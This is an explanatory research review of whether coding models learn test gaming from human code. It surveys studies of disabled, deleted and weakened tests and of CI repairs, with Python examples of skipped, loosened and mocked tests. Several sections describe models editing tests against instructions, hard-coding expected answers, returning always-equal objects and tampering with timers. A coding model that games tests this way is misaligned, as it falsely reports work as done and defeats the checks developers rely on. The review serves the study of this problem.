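# Skipped tests, disabled assertions and heavy mocking in human code as a possible source of test gaming by coding models

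## How coding models learn from human code and are rewarded by tests

Coding models are language models that write and edit software. A developer gives the model a task, such as a bug report, and access to a repository, which holds the code, tests and change history of one project. The model reads files, edits them and runs the tests. Companies train these models in two broad stages. The model first learns to predict code that people wrote, much of it from public repositories. It then attempts programming tasks and receives a reward if the tests pass.

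Some of the resulting models engage in *test gaming*, which means making tests pass, or appear to pass, without doing the work the tests are meant to check. For example, they delete a failing test, or write code that recognizes the test's input and returns the expected answer.

Developers have skipped, deleted and loosened tests, or removed the real checks from them, since long before coding models existed. Public repositories contain examples, often with a comment or commit message explaining why. Models may have learned the habit from this code, and later training may only have made it stronger. This *inheritance claim* is hard to test because the same behavior could arise in several other ways.

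### One test, weakened three ways

A unit test is a short piece of code that runs one small part of a program and checks the result. The check itself is an assertion, a statement that compares the actual result with the expected one and fails if they differ. Here is a function with a test for it:

```python
def total(price, quantity):
    return price + quantity

def test_total():
    assert total(3, 4) == 12
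```

The function ought to multiply and instead it adds. In the format that pytest's *Get Started* guide shows, pytest (a popular test tool for Python) would report `assert 7 == 12` and add that 7 came from `total(3, 4)`. The developer now knows what is wrong and roughly where. Each of the following versions makes the complaint go away:

```python
# skipped
@pytest.mark.skip(reason="failing, look at later")
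def test_total():
    assert total(3, 4) == 12

# loosened
def test_total():
    assert total(3, 4) > 0

# mocked
def test_total():
    total = Mock(return_value=12)
    assert total(3, 4) == 12
```

The function still adds in all three versions. The skipped test never runs, and the loosened one accepts any positive number. The last version replaces the function under test with a mock, a stand-in object that returns a prepared answer, so the assertion compares 12 with 12 and the real code never runs. Python's *unittest.mock* library supplies the `Mock` object.

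All of these tools have legitimate uses, which is the main difficulty in this subject. pytest's *How to use skip and xfail* gives examples such as skipping a Windows-only test on other operating systems and skipping a test that needs a database that is currently unavailable. A related marker, `xfail`, is for tests that a developer expects to fail, for example because of a known bug. By default, pytest still runs the test, but it counts the failure separately and lets the suite pass. pytest also counts skipped tests but shows the details only if the developer asks for them.

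In Java the equivalent marker is `@Disabled`. According to JUnit's *Disabling Tests* page, giving a reason is optional, though the JUnit team recommends it, and the page's example reads "Disabled until bug #99 has been fixed". The test in that example presumably failed correctly, but the note cites a recorded bug, so the skip hides nothing. Without the note, the same marker could be an *evasive skip*, one meant to hide a failure that the test correctly reported, even though the code that runs would be identical.

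Mocks also have legitimate uses but can be overused. *Test Doubles*, a chapter by Trenk and Bly in Google's book on software engineering, describes a shop that charges credit cards. To avoid paying transaction fees on every run, the test uses a fake card service that approves everything. This is enough to check that the shop's code rejects an expired card, since the code should do so before contacting the service. But Google's engineers mocked far too much, and after several years they had countless tests that took constant upkeep "while rarely finding bugs". A developer can over-mock without intending to deceive, by replacing so much real code that the test mostly checks the mocks' prepared answers.

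### Why a red build presses a developer to act

Most teams run their tests automatically through continuous integration (CI), in which everyone often merges their changes into a shared codebase and a server builds the program and runs the tests on each merge. The build is green if everything passes and red if anything fails. Martin Fowler writes in *Continuous Integration* (2024) that "99.9% green is still red", and he quotes the programmer Kent Beck: "nobody has a higher priority task than fixing the build".

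Fixing a broken build is urgent because it holds up everyone else. Continuous Delivery's *Continuous Integration* page lists three questions for checking whether a team really practices CI, and the last is whether the team typically fixes a broken build within ten minutes. According to GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks*, a failed required check also blocks a change from merging, but a job skipped by a condition in the configuration reports "Success".

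*Essential Continuous Integration Practices*, a guide from the open-source project Plone adapted from a book by Jez Humble and David Farley, forbids going home on a broken build and gives a developer ten minutes to fix one before reverting the change. The next rule is "Don't Comment Out Failing Tests". The guide explains that developers often start doing this once a team enforces the time limit, and calls the impulse understandable but wrong. It recommends fixing the code if the change broke something, modifying the test if one of its assumptions no longer holds, or deleting the test if the feature it covered no longer exists.

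Two of those three honest repairs are edits to the tests. Given only the edit, a researcher or a model in training may be unable to tell an honest deletion from a dishonest one. Dishonest deletion is an old problem. *The Finger Is Not The Test* (2011), a Third Bit blog post about explaining testing to junior developers, lists what "all the tests pass" does not mean, starting with commenting out the failing tests and removing the failing assertions.

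### From repositories to rewards

During pretraining, a model learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text and code, the pretraining corpus, from the tokens before it. This objective does not distinguish good engineering from bad. If developers tend to write a skip marker at a certain point, that is the right prediction there.

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes how Alibaba's Qwen Team continued training an existing base model on GitHub code in 370 programming languages. About 600 billion tokens of this were repository-level data, included so that the model could learn how files depend on one another. The team also turned pull requests, which are proposed changes with a description, into exercises containing the problem, the code before the change, and the developer's edit.

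The format of the training data matters to the claim that models inherit test gaming from human code. A file with a skipped test shows the skip marker and perhaps a reason, but usually not the failure that came before. A pull request titled "disable failing test to unblock release" shows both the failure and the response. A model trained on enough pull requests like that could plausibly learn to respond to failing tests by disabling them.

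Before reinforcement learning, developers usually also train on worked examples. The Qwen Team had a larger model carry out coding tasks and discarded the transcripts of failed attempts. If the larger model had passed a task by gaming the tests, that filter alone would not have removed the transcript.

Reinforcement learning then uses the model's own attempts. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) sets out how a pull request becomes a task:

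1. An automated pipeline splits the merged change into the part that fixed the bug and the part that added or altered tests.
2. It restores the repository to its state before the fix and writes a script that runs the tests.
3. It checks that the script fails on the broken code and passes once the developer's fix is in place.
4. The model receives the description and the broken code, and works on it. The script then returns pass or fail, and this is the reward.

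The model makes many attempts, or *rollouts*, and training raises the probability of whatever it did in the rewarded ones. Gui (2026) points out in *Coding or Cheating?* that such training reinforces behavior that earns the reward but defeats its intent, just as it reinforces a real solution. The Qwen Team ran into such behavior before any model had started on the tasks, when some of the agents it used to build the test environments took superficial shortcuts. The team had to filter out scripts that did not really verify anything.

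### Test gaming in models

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests in existing coding benchmarks to contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. In the paper's illustration, the task is to write a function that recognizes prime numbers, but the altered test requires 7 to be classified as not prime. A model can pass by adding a line that returns `False` when the input is 7. Some models edited the test itself after the researchers had told them not to, and some returned an object that compares as equal to anything, so that every comparison succeeded.

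Test gaming is one form of *reward hacking*, which means earning high reward while failing the task that the reward should measure. Zhong and colleagues mention a case of reward hacking that isn't test gaming, in which the evaluation organization METR caught models tampering with the time function to fool a scoring program.

Models also game tests on ordinary training tasks. The Qwen Team's automated review of one model's rollouts on its training tasks flagged tampering with the tests' expected results in 3.69% of rollouts and overfitting to visible tests in 30%. The second figure is probably less reliable, because overfitting can look much like the work of a programmer who reads the tests before writing the code.

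### The four links of the inheritance claim

To get from a developer's skipped test to a model's gamed one, four things have to be true:

1. Test-weakening changes are common in the pretraining corpus.
2. The model learns them as responses to failing tests, and not just as things that turn up in test files.
3. The model produces them, at least occasionally, before reinforcement learning begins.
4. Reward then strengthens them.

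The claim fails if any one of these is false. Developers might skip tests often, but the companies' filters might drop most of that code. Or a model might know what a skip marker is but never add one when a test fails, in which case reward would have no behavior learned from human code to reinforce.

There are also rival explanations, and each could produce test gaming in a model that had never seen a human skip a test:

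- *Trial and error.* The model stumbles on an exploit during reinforcement learning and the reward makes it stick; Gui argues for something like this in the case of models that search a repository for the finished fix, which he calls a shortcut learned in training environments that leaked the answer.
- *Demonstrations.* The worked examples contain cheating, and Khalifa (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, found that 1% of such examples in the fine-tuning data was enough for the behavior to resurface in later reinforcement learning.
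- *Text about AI.* The model has read that AI systems cheat on tests and acts the part; *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which models trained on documents about what reward models prefer went on to behave accordingly.
- *General reward-seeking.* The model optimizes for whatever it believes the grader rewards, and gaming tests is simply what that amounts to in coding.
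- *Bad tasks.* The tests are wrong or impossible to satisfy honestly, as with some that the Qwen Team found in its own data, where the expected output contained a typing error.

These explanations could all be true, and so could the inheritance claim. A single model might have learned from human code to skip tests, and learned by trial and error to create objects that compare equal to anything, since a working developer would seem to have little reason to write such objects.

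### Which evidence bears on which link

Researchers can use repository histories, build logs, scans of test code and developers' comments to find out how common test-weakening is in human code, and sometimes how much of it is evasive. To show that these patterns reached a model, they would have to count them in an actual training corpus after filtering.

It is harder to find out whether the model learned these patterns as legitimate testing practices or as ways to evade failing tests. Comparisons with people help a little. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) reports that 36% of coding agents' test commits add mocks, against 26% of other test commits. But many mocks are unrelated to failing tests, and an agent could exceed the human rate for reasons that have little to do with imitation. A more direct approach is to give a model failing tests with reasons for skipping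 them, and check whether it can distinguish legitimate skips from evasive ones.

To see whether a model games tests before reinforcement learning, researchers have it attempt many tasks and count how often each exploit appears. This frequency is the exploit's *base rate*. *SimHack* (2026) forecasts the training step at which half of a model's rollouts involve hacking. It cites earlier work showing that the initial frequency helps predict when this happens, though training dynamics also matter.

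A base rate can show that a model tends to game tests, but not where it learned to, since a habit learned from worked examples would look the same as one learned from GitHub. A very low rate does not rule out inheritance from human code. At one exploit per 10,000 attempts, a training run of 64,000 rollouts would still contain about six, and training could reinforce every one that passed. However, a model trying things more or less at random could also produce a rate that low.

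Researchers can study the effect of reward by measuring a model at intervals during training, or by comparing two sibling models, only one of which had extra reinforcement learning. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, a version that DeepSeek tuned by reinforcement learning. V3 had an exploit rate of 0.6% and R1-Zero had a rate of 13.9%, according to the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), which treats the result as suggestive. Reward may have strengthened exploits the model already had, but the result fits equally well with the model finding new ones by trial and error. The benchmark also covers exploits in tool use generally, and test gaming is only one kind.

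Only an experiment on the training data can test the whole chain from human code to test gaming. Researchers would train two versions of a model, one on the original corpus and one on a corpus with test-weakening code added or removed. They would then put both through the same reinforcement learning and compare how much each games its tests. If removing the human examples didn't change how early or how often gaming appeared, that would be strong evidence against the claim that models inherit it from human code, however many skipped tests the repositories contain.

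## Repository histories: why developers disable tests and whether the tests come back

The inheritance claim depends first on weakened tests being common in human code. Researchers can check this in repository histories, which keep every commit (a saved set of edits with a message). The commits show when a developer disabled a test, what the developer wrote about it, and whether anyone re-enabled it.

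*How Disabled Tests Manifest in Test Maintainability Challenges?* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2021) traces disabled tests through 15 open-source Java systems, including the data-processing systems Hadoop and Flink and the build tool Maven. The researchers started from the 1,000 most-starred Java projects on GitHub and kept the active ones in the top tenth for size, popularity and number of commits. Between January 2015 and January 2020, the 15 systems accumulated about 122,000 commits, and their test code grew from 1.4 million lines to 3.3 million.

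### Following a test from commit to commit

A disabled test stays in the code but does not run. Kim and colleagues looked for four ways of disabling one:

1. adding JUnit's older skip marker, `@Ignore`, to a test or a whole class of tests
2. setting `enabled=false` on the test's `@Test` marker, which the TestNG framework allows
3. deleting the `@Test` marker, so that the framework no longer recognizes the method as a test
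4. commenting out the whole test or class

The third is hard to spot, because a method without `@Test` may be a helper that was never a test. The researchers' tool counted such a method as disabled only if it had been an active test in an earlier version or became one later. To follow renamed or moved tests, the researchers adapted RefactoringMiner, an existing program that recognizes such changes.

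The tool found 3,111 disabling changes. The researchers checked 584 of its detections by hand, including disablings, re-enablings and deletions of disabled tests. They judged 97% of all the checked detections correct, and 98% of the disablings.

The researchers could not measure how many cases their tool missed, but it certainly missed some. It could not detect tests written for JUnit 3, which doesn't use `@Test`, or commented-out tests with ordinary prose mixed into the code. The researchers also chose not to count commented-out assertions. Their figures leave out changes that removed a test's only assertion, loosened it, or mocked the code under test. The count of 3,111 is therefore roughly a minimum for one kind of test-weakening change.

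### How common disabling is

Kim and colleagues report 3,111 changes that disabled tests, 19% more than the 2,615 simple refactorings of test code they counted. Refactorings reorganize code without changing what it does, and the count included only renaming a method, class or parameter, or changing a parameter's type. Most of the gap comes from whole classes, since developers disabled 530 test classes and renamed only 120. For individual tests, the two counts are nearly equal, at 2,581 and 2,495.

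Disabling changes outnumber refactorings, but they appear in fewer commits (949, compared with 1,334) because developers who disable tests tend to disable several at once. Those 949 commits are about 0.8% of all the commits studied. Commits are probably the better unit for the inheritance claim, because a developer who switches off ten tests when a server is down has made one decision, and the change gives a model one example of it to learn from.

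So disabling tests is a small but regular part of developers' work. At the same rate, a project with 10,000 commits would contain nearly 80 that disable tests.

### Why developers disabled the tests

To find the reasons, two of the researchers examined a random sample of 349 disabled tests from all 15 systems. They read the commit messages, test code, nearby comments and any bug reports, and each sorted the cases independently before they settled their differences. Their agreement was substantial, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.7 (a measure that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement). Nine cases were detection errors. The paper's counts vary slightly from place to place, and those below come from its full breakdown, which covers 327 tests.

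| Reason | Tests | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding a test failure | 133 (41%) | 81 during work on a bug fix, 42 flaky tests, 7 failures that developers would not fix, 2 slow tests, 1 incompatible library |
| Precaution during feature work | 78 (24%) | 62 for new or improved features, 12 for features on their way out, 4 during refactoring |
| Left for manual testing | 38 (12%) | 24 that need manual setup, 13 that are expensive to run, 1 experiment |
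| Trouble with outside software | 21 (6%) | 17 with dependencies that are hard to maintain, 4 waiting for an update |
| Test design | 16 (5%) | 14 unneeded tests inherited from another class, 2 redundant tests |
| Other | 41 (13%) | 32 with no discoverable reason, 5 obsolete tests, 4 mistakes |

Most of the 133 cases labelled "hiding a test failure" were not evasive, despite the name. In 81 of them, developers disabled a failing test while they worked on the bug, and some filed a bug report as a reminder to restore the test. Another 42 tests were flaky, meaning that they passed and failed on the same code, so a failure might have nothing to do with the latest change.

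The clearest candidates for evasion are the seven tests, about 2% of those classified, whose failures developers had given up on. Kim and colleagues found no mention of these tests in the projects' issue trackers or documents, and developers re-enabled none of them during the study. Adding the rest of the failure group and all 32 unexplained cases brings the total to 165, or about half of the classified tests. The share of evasive skips could be anywhere from about 2% to about half. The lower end seems more likely, because developers had used a public issue tracker to document most of the tests that stayed disabled, and they would be unlikely to do that for failures they wanted to hide.

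The second part of the inheritance claim is that models learn to disable tests *in response to failure*. Human repository histories do contain examples of this, and if the sample's proportions also hold for commits, roughly one commit in 300 disables a test because it fails. But in the most common case, the developer is also fixing the bug. A model would be gaming the test if it learned only to skip it, without learning to repair the code and then restore the test.

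### What became of the disabled tests

Kim and colleagues followed 3,017 disabled tests to the end of the study period. At that point, 1,251 (41%) were still disabled, and developers had re-enabled 918 (30%) and deleted 848 (28%). Developers had re-enabled 21 of the still-disabled tests and then disabled them again, in some cases because the test had started failing again.

The median time was 39 days to re-enable a test and 92 days to delete one. Tests that were still disabled had been off for a median of 793 days. These are probably medians of averages, perhaps one average per project, because Kim and colleagues describe them as distributions of average times. The shortest reported time to re-enable a test, 8.4 days, also suggests averaging, since some developers reversed accidental disablings immediately. Many individual tests may therefore have come back much sooner than 39 days.

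The 39-day figure is also easy to misread because it covers only the tests that came back. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) identifies a similar pitfall in calculating how long code lasts using only code that has already disappeared. Kim and colleagues avoid this by reporting the three outcomes separately. Their figures suggest that most disabled tests don't return, but that those that do tend to return within a few months.

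Many tests seem to stay disabled because developers forget about them. The researchers sampled 141 tests that were still disabled. Only 10% were connected to an unresolved issue, and 22% had no documentation in the issue tracker. For the other 68%, developers had resolved the issue but left the test off. In the database system Hive, for example, several tests stayed disabled after developers had closed the relevant bug reports.

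Of 1,011 changes that re-enabled a test, 582 (58%) did not modify it. In those cases the test was probably sound, and the problem was in the code or in the environment where the test ran.

### Skipping as good practice

Some teams skip tests as a deliberate part of careful work. Sarma, Jacobs and colleagues (2015), in *Unit testing, model validation, and biological simulation*, describe this practice in OpenWorm, an open-science project to build a computer model of the roundworm *C. elegans*. OpenWorm's developers write some tests before the code that should pass them. These tests fail until the code is written, which would cause continuous integration to reject every early contribution. The developers therefore skip them or mark them as expected failures, and switch them on as the code arrives. The share of tests that pass then measures progress toward a goal the team set in advance.

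They do the same with scientific data. A developer adds a test for facts not yet in the project's database, and the team skips it until someone collects those facts from published research. The team then runs the test to check whether the new data are usable.

These skips hide no fault, because the code to be tested does not exist yet. But someone has to remember to enable the test later, and Sarma and colleagues do not count how often that happened. In the Java systems, developers re-enabled only 30 of the 62 sampled tests they had disabled for new or improved features. In one such case, Flink's developers commented out tests for retrieving log files and left a note to activate them once the new web interface supported this.

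An expected-failure marker can reduce the forgetting. Here is one on the `total` test from the previous section:

```python
@pytest.mark.xfail(reason="adds instead of multiplying, bug 99",
                   strict=True)
def test_total():
    assert total(3, 4) == 12
```

Once someone corrects `total`, this test passes, and the `strict` setting makes pytest treat the unexpected pass as a failure. The developer then has to remove the marker to make the build pass. If the test had a skip marker instead, pytest would not run it, and no one would have a reason to look at it again. The strict setting would be a nuisance on a flaky test, though, because the build would fail whenever the test happened to pass.

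The marker also leaves the original expectation in place. Changing `12` to `7` would produce a green build too, but it would remove the evidence that the function was wrong. *SWE-sweep* (2026), which examines whether coding agents can find and fix bugs on their own, makes this distinction in its instructions for reviewing test changes. Under those instructions, replacing the expected value for the same input contradicts the earlier test, but adding a skip or `xfail` marker doesn't, because it only records that the test isn't expected to run cleanly.

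### The reasons developers write down

Some code-checking tools require a reason for every skip. SonarSource's *Java static code analysis*, a catalog of automatic checks, includes a rule that flags any `@Ignore` or `@Disabled` marker without an explanation. According to the catalog, a test skipped without explanation "may never be reactivated". The rule also catches a less visible kind of skip, an assumption that can never hold, such as `assumeFalse(true)`, which makes JUnit abandon the test at that line. A ticket number is enough to satisfy the rule, which doesn't check whether the reason is a good one.

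The Java histories offer only weak support for SonarSource's warning. Developers re-enabled 7 of the 32 tests (22%) that had been disabled for no reason Kim and colleagues could find. That is lower than the 30% for all disabled tests, but with only 32 cases the difference could easily be chance. Many tests disabled for a known reason also stayed disabled. Developers restored only 7 of the 42 flaky tests and 6 of the 21 tests with dependency problems.

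Developers' written reasons for skipping tests vary widely in how much they explain. *A First Look at the Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Test Code* (2025) classifies comments in which developers acknowledge shortcuts in their tests, including 39 about skipped tests. In one, the developer explains that a compression format works only with version 1.9 or later of the Avro data library. In another, the developer writes that the tests need a real file store and do not work on the mock. Both skips would be legitimate if the comments are accurate. In a third, the developer mentions skipping the test but gives no reason.

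Other comments describe a problem but don't show whether the skip was justified. Test Smell Catalog's *Ignored Test* page shows a Java test with the note "disabled for now as this test is too flaky". In an example from *Understanding Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Test Code* (2025), a developer commented out the `@Test` line and blamed what currently happens when the program's shutdown routine starts. Either developer might have been dealing with a bad test or avoiding a real bug.

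### Tests that pass without checking anything

A disabled test can at least show up in the test report as skipped, provided the developer used a marker. A *rotten green test* shows up as a pass, although one or more of its assertions never ran. Martinez, Etien and colleagues (2019), in *RTj*, give an example from Sentinel, an open-source project of the Chinese company Alibaba. Simplified and translated into Python, it looks like this:

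```python
def test_list_windows():
    windows = new_array().list()    # always empty
    for window in windows:
        assert window in expected
```

The assertion is inside a loop over a list that is always empty, so Python never runs it and the test passes regardless of what the list should contain. Checking first that the list isn't empty would expose the problem.

The tool that Martinez and colleagues built, RTj, reads the source code to find the assertions in each test. It then runs the tests while recording which lines execute, and flags assertions that never ran. The researchers applied it to 67 popular Java projects and found 427 rotten tests in 26 of them. The tests fell into four groups:

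- 253 had assertions in a branch that did not run, such as an `if` whose condition was always false.
- 110 had assertions that did not run for some other reason, as in the Sentinel example.
- 48 returned early, before reaching their assertions.
- 16 contained an assertion that the developer had written so as to always fail, in place of the framework's own command for failing a test.

The last group is a poor fit because RTj does not check whether those assertions ran. The other groups also need care, because a test may have one branch for Java 9 and another for older versions, and only one can run at a time. RTj labels such tests as special cases.

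The problem was concentrated in a few projects. Ten held 369 of the 427 tests, and the planning software OptaPlanner alone had 111. The Java figures do not include the total number of tests, so they cannot be used to calculate a rate. *Rotten Green Tests* (Delplanque, Ducasse and colleagues, 2019) reports 294 rotten tests among 19,905, or about 1.5%, in Pharo, a much less widely used programming language.

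Martinez and colleagues think the developers were very likely unaware that these assertions never ran. Rotten tests are therefore weak evidence for the inheritance claim. A model might learn from them to write tests that cannot fail. But nothing suggests that the developers wrote them to get rid of a failure, so a model would not learn from them to respond to a failing test by writing one that cannot fail.

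### Python and JavaScript

There is much less data on skip markers in languages other than Java. This is a limitation because much of the research on test gaming by models uses Python. The closest counterpart to the Java work is *A Trend Analysis of Test Smells in Python Test Code* (Fushihara, Aman and colleagues, 2023), which used a detector to search the commit histories of 100 open-source Python projects for 18 kinds of test smell, or recurring design flaws in test code. One of the 18 is the skip marker `@unittest.skip`, from Python's built-in test framework.

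Skip markers made up only 0.9% of the smells in the projects' latest versions. Of the 76 projects where the detector found at least one smell, 67% never had a skip marker. The number of markers rose strongly over time in 16% of the 76 and fell strongly in 4%. The increases may only reflect growing test suites, because Fushihara and colleagues did not divide the number of markers by the number of tests.

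These figures suggest that skip markers are uncommon in Python, but they leave out pytest's own markers. They also can't be compared directly with the Java results, because one is a share of all test smells and the other is a share of commits. The researchers did not record why developers skipped the tests, and neither count includes expected-failure markers.

The nearest evidence for JavaScript concerns a tool that skips tests. *A Systematic Evaluation of Environmental Flakiness in JavaScript Tests* (2026) identifies 65 projects whose test results depended on the operating system, the browser or the version of Node.js, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. The researchers then built a tool that skips such tests in unsuitable environments so that the build can continue, and reports that it has skipped them. These skips are legitimate, and the paper does not measure how often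 JavaScript developers skip tests themselves, for this reason or for worse ones.

### What the histories leave out

Kim and colleagues counted only changes that reached a project's main branch. They suspected that developers disable tests more often on side branches, where features and fixes are still unfinished. Many teams also combine a branch's commits into one before merging it, which erases the record of any test that someone disabled and then restored on the branch. Both effects would make the study undercount how often developers disable tests.

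The data include no private code. Developers at companies might skip more tests under deadline pressure or fewer under strict review, and public histories don't show which. This matters less for the inheritance claim, since public repositories supply much of the code that models learn from. A bigger concern is that the 15 Java systems are unusually well maintained for public code. Most belong to the Apache Software Foundation and have many contributors and public issue trackers. A solo developer on a small project may have fewer tests to disable and less reason to explain skipping one.

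Developers' intent is the hardest thing to recover. The researchers could classify cases only from what developers had written or what was clear from the code, and a developer who wants to hide a failure has little reason to mention it. Some commit messages in the unexplained group were little more than "Disable Test", which a careless, hurried or dishonest developer could have written.

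## Build logs: how failing builds are made to pass

CI servers record which builds failed and which commits came next, information that repository histories usually lack. Researchers can therefore look at what changed each time a failing build was made to pass. The cases that matter most for the claim that models learn test gaming from human code are those where the developer changed only the tests.

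### What developers change to get back to green

*Measuring the Cost of Regression Testing in Practice* (Labuschagne, Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2017) studied 61 open-source Java projects that used the CI service Travis and found 1,381 cases in which a single failing build came between two passing ones. Flaky tests probably caused some of these failures, and in those cases the developer's next edit was not what made the build pass. To identify them, the researchers tried to rerun each failed build three times. About a third could no longer be run, usually because some outside software had disappeared, which left 935. The three runs gave differing results for 120 of these, which the researchers excluded as flaky.

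The table shows what developers had changed when the build broke and what they changed to repair it, as percentages of the remaining 815 failures.

| Changed before the failure | Repaired in code only | Repaired in tests only | Repaired in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 43.8 | 6.0 | 8.4 |
| Tests only | 2.9 | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| Both | 12.0 | 9.5 | 12.0 |
| Total | 58.7 | 19.3 | 22.0 |

Most repairs changed only the code, as you would expect if the tests were finding bugs. Developers repaired 19.3% of the failures, or about 157, by changing only the tests. In roughly two-thirds of those cases, they had already been editing tests when the build broke, so the failing test may have been new or unfinished. In the other third (6.0% of all failures, or about 49), the developer changed the code, the build failed, and the developer then changed only the tests, which looks more like test gaming.

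Even that can be an honest correction. Suppose the shop from the first section starts charging 25% tax, and a developer updates `total` so that `total(3, 4)` returns 15. The old test now fails because it still expects 12, and the right repair is to change 12 to 15. But changing 12 to 7 to match the broken version, which adds 3 and 4 instead of multiplying them, would count toward the same 6.0%.

Labuschagne and colleagues looked closely at only seven tests, chosen because they had needed repair more often than they had found bugs. One relied on the database ignoring case in email addresses, and it failed on a database that didn't. Developers disabled another, which they knew was flaky, after its second failure. In a third case, new tests failed on their first run and the developers repaired them by changing constants, which could mean correcting a typo or copying the program's output into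 the test.

New tests that fail are common in some projects. *T Evos*, which covers 8,093 commits in 12 Java projects, reports 821 new test failures after excluding flaky ones. In 18% of them, the commit that introduced the failure had also added or modified the failing test's file. Many of these tests seem to have been written for a bug the developer was about to fix. Such a test is supposed to fail until the bug is fixed, and changing it afterward may just be part of writing it.

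The 19.3% is an uncertain estimate of how often developers change the tests to make a failing build pass. Labuschagne and colleagues covered only failures that lasted a single build, although failures lasted 2.9 builds on average. They also left out the fifth of projects with the most failures. A developer is probably more tempted to disable a test that has been failing for weeks, but the study would have excluded such a case. The 22% of repairs that changed both code and tests could also include some weakened tests.

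### Deleting the failing test

In *Understanding Test Deletion in Java Applications*, Bhatta, Kendemah and Jha (2025) searched seven projects for commits that deleted tests. They found 32,871 apparent deletions and confirmed 24,431 of them by hand. In the remaining cases, developers had renamed, moved or merged the tests.

Across the seven projects, 0.47% of commits deleted a test, but nine-tenths of all commits came from one unusual project, Google's compatibility test suite for Android. The rate in the other six works out to 1.5%, nearly twice the rate at which developers disabled tests in the Java systems Kim and colleagues studied.

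The researchers then looked for the reasons behind the 7,326 deletions in those six projects. They counted a test as obsolete if it called a function that developers had removed, or if it no longer compiled. They ran the remaining tests on the version of the program just before the deletion:

- 6,694 (91.4%) were obsolete.
- 518 (7%) passed, and the researchers called these redundant.
- 114 (1.6%) failed.

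All 114 failing tests came from the date library Joda-Time. They were placeholders with no meaningful content, which the developers had written to fail, and nearly all were gone within four days. So Bhatta and colleagues found no case of a developer deleting a real test that was failing.

Their method would miss one of the most likely cases, though. Suppose a developer changes `total` to add instead of multiply, sees `test_total` fail locally, and commits the broken function together with the deletion of the test. The test passes on the version just before that commit, so the researchers would call it redundant. The 518 redundant tests could include deletions like this. The most suspicious are 103 whose removal left some code untested and that were not replaced by a new test in the same commit. Almost all of these came from one project, the code checker PMD, and the researchers could not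 say why developers had deleted them.

Pinto, Sinha and Orso (2012) avoided this problem in an older study of the same six projects, *Understanding Myths and Realities of Test-Suite Evolution*, by running each deleted test on the new version of the program. They compared successive releases and counted 2,541 deleted tests, of which 1,482 (58%) no longer compiled, 947 (37%) still passed, and 112 (4%) ran and failed. If a developer had deleted a test to hide a bug, it would be in the last group. The researchers examined 30 of the 112 at random and found that all 30 were obsolete. One of them checked that the charting library JFreeChart returned nothing when asked for the year before 1900, because the library treated years before 1900 as invalid. The next release accepted earlier years, so the developers rightly removed the test.

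A sample of 30 contained no evasive deletions, so the full group of 112 probably contains no more than about nine, which would be less than 0.4% of all deletions. However, this comparison can't detect a test that developers added and deleted between two releases.

The two studies report different shares of obsolete tests (58% and 91.4%), mainly because Pinto and colleagues counted many renamed and moved tests as deletions, as they suspected. They found that 56% of all test changes were additions and 15% were deletions. Labuschagne and colleagues swap the two figures when citing them, which makes deletion look like the most common change.

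Developers seem much more likely to disable a failing test than to delete it. In the six projects, Bhatta and colleagues found failing tests in only four deletion commits out of about 48,000, and those tests were the placeholders. The Java histories in the previous section suggest that roughly one commit in 300 disables a test because it fails. Developers later delete some of the disabled tests, but by then the tests no longer break the build, so the deletions would not look like responses to failures.

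### Editing the assertion

A developer can also keep the test and weaken its assertion. The best available counts come from Pinto and colleagues, who identified 1,121 repairs in which a test would have failed on the new release but passed after the developer edited it. Developers removed an assertion in 271 of these repairs (24%), added one in 233 (21%) and changed an expected value in 61 (5%).

Most of the repairs also changed how the test calls the program, which suggests that the program's interface had changed and developers had to update the test to match. Developers edited only the assertions in 111 repairs (10%), which is a rough upper limit on how many repairs only loosened an assertion. The true number is probably much lower, because the 111 also include legitimate updates, such as changing an expected value from 12 to 15.

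Raising a tolerance is harder to notice than removing an assertion. Tests of decimal numbers usually allow a small error, because computers round. Here is a Python version of a check from the library Commons Math, followed by a loosened copy:

```python
# accepts almost nothing but the right answer, about 7.07
assert distance(v1, v2) == pytest.approx(50 ** 0.5, abs=1e-12)

# accepts anything from about 6.07 to 8.07
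assert distance(v1, v2) == pytest.approx(50 ** 0.5, abs=1)
```

Pinto and colleagues did not count raised tolerances separately. They would fall under the study's category of modified assertions with an unchanged expected value, which appeared in 37 repairs (3%). Raised tolerances therefore seem to have been rare in these six projects, although they might be more common in scientific or machine-learning code, where results vary more.

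Researchers have automated this kind of edit. Pinto and colleagues describe ReAssert, a tool that suggests repairs for failing Java tests. One of its strategies replaces the expected value with the value the program returned, and another reverses the comparison. Applied to the broken `total`, the first would change the expected value from 12 to 7. This is a useful shortcut if the developer knows that the new behavior is correct, but it does the same thing as test gaming if nobody checks.

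These counts include only tests that would otherwise have failed. Pinto and colleagues also found developers removing assertions from tests that would have passed anyway, but did not report how often.

### Leaving the build red

Developers often leave a failing build alone, at least for a while. *Continuous Integration Theater* (Felidré, Furtado and colleagues, 2019) reports that 85% of 1,270 projects on Travis had at least one broken build that took more than four days to fix. One slow repair in several years is enough to count a project, so the figure is weak evidence of how projects usually behave. Project size seems to matter more. Very small Java projects left a build broken for an average of 20 days, compared with two days for large ones. The data end in 2016.

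Most failures are short in more recent data from GitHub Actions, GitHub's own CI service. In *Stuck on Red?*, Talebzadeh Bardsiri, Mens and colleagues (2026) examined 30.9 million runs from February to September 2026. They grouped consecutive failures of the same workflow (an automated task such as building or testing) into about 711,000 failing streaks. The median streak lasted 1.9 hours, but a fifth of streaks lasted more than a day, and these made up 92% of the total time workflows spent failing.

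In 42% of the streaks, the workflow started passing again without any change to the repository. Developers may have rerun it, or an outside service may have recovered. Either way, there was no repair for a model to learn from. Test failures had started only 21 of the 100 streaks whose logs the researchers read. In 14 of those 21, the same version of the code had both passed and failed, which suggests that the tests were flaky.

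Developers have some reason to doubt that their change caused a failing build. *Is this Build Failure Related to my Patch?* (2026) classifies 371 reasons that developers gave for calling a failure unrelated to their change. Interference from outside software accounted for 19%, and failures that went away on a rerun for 17%.

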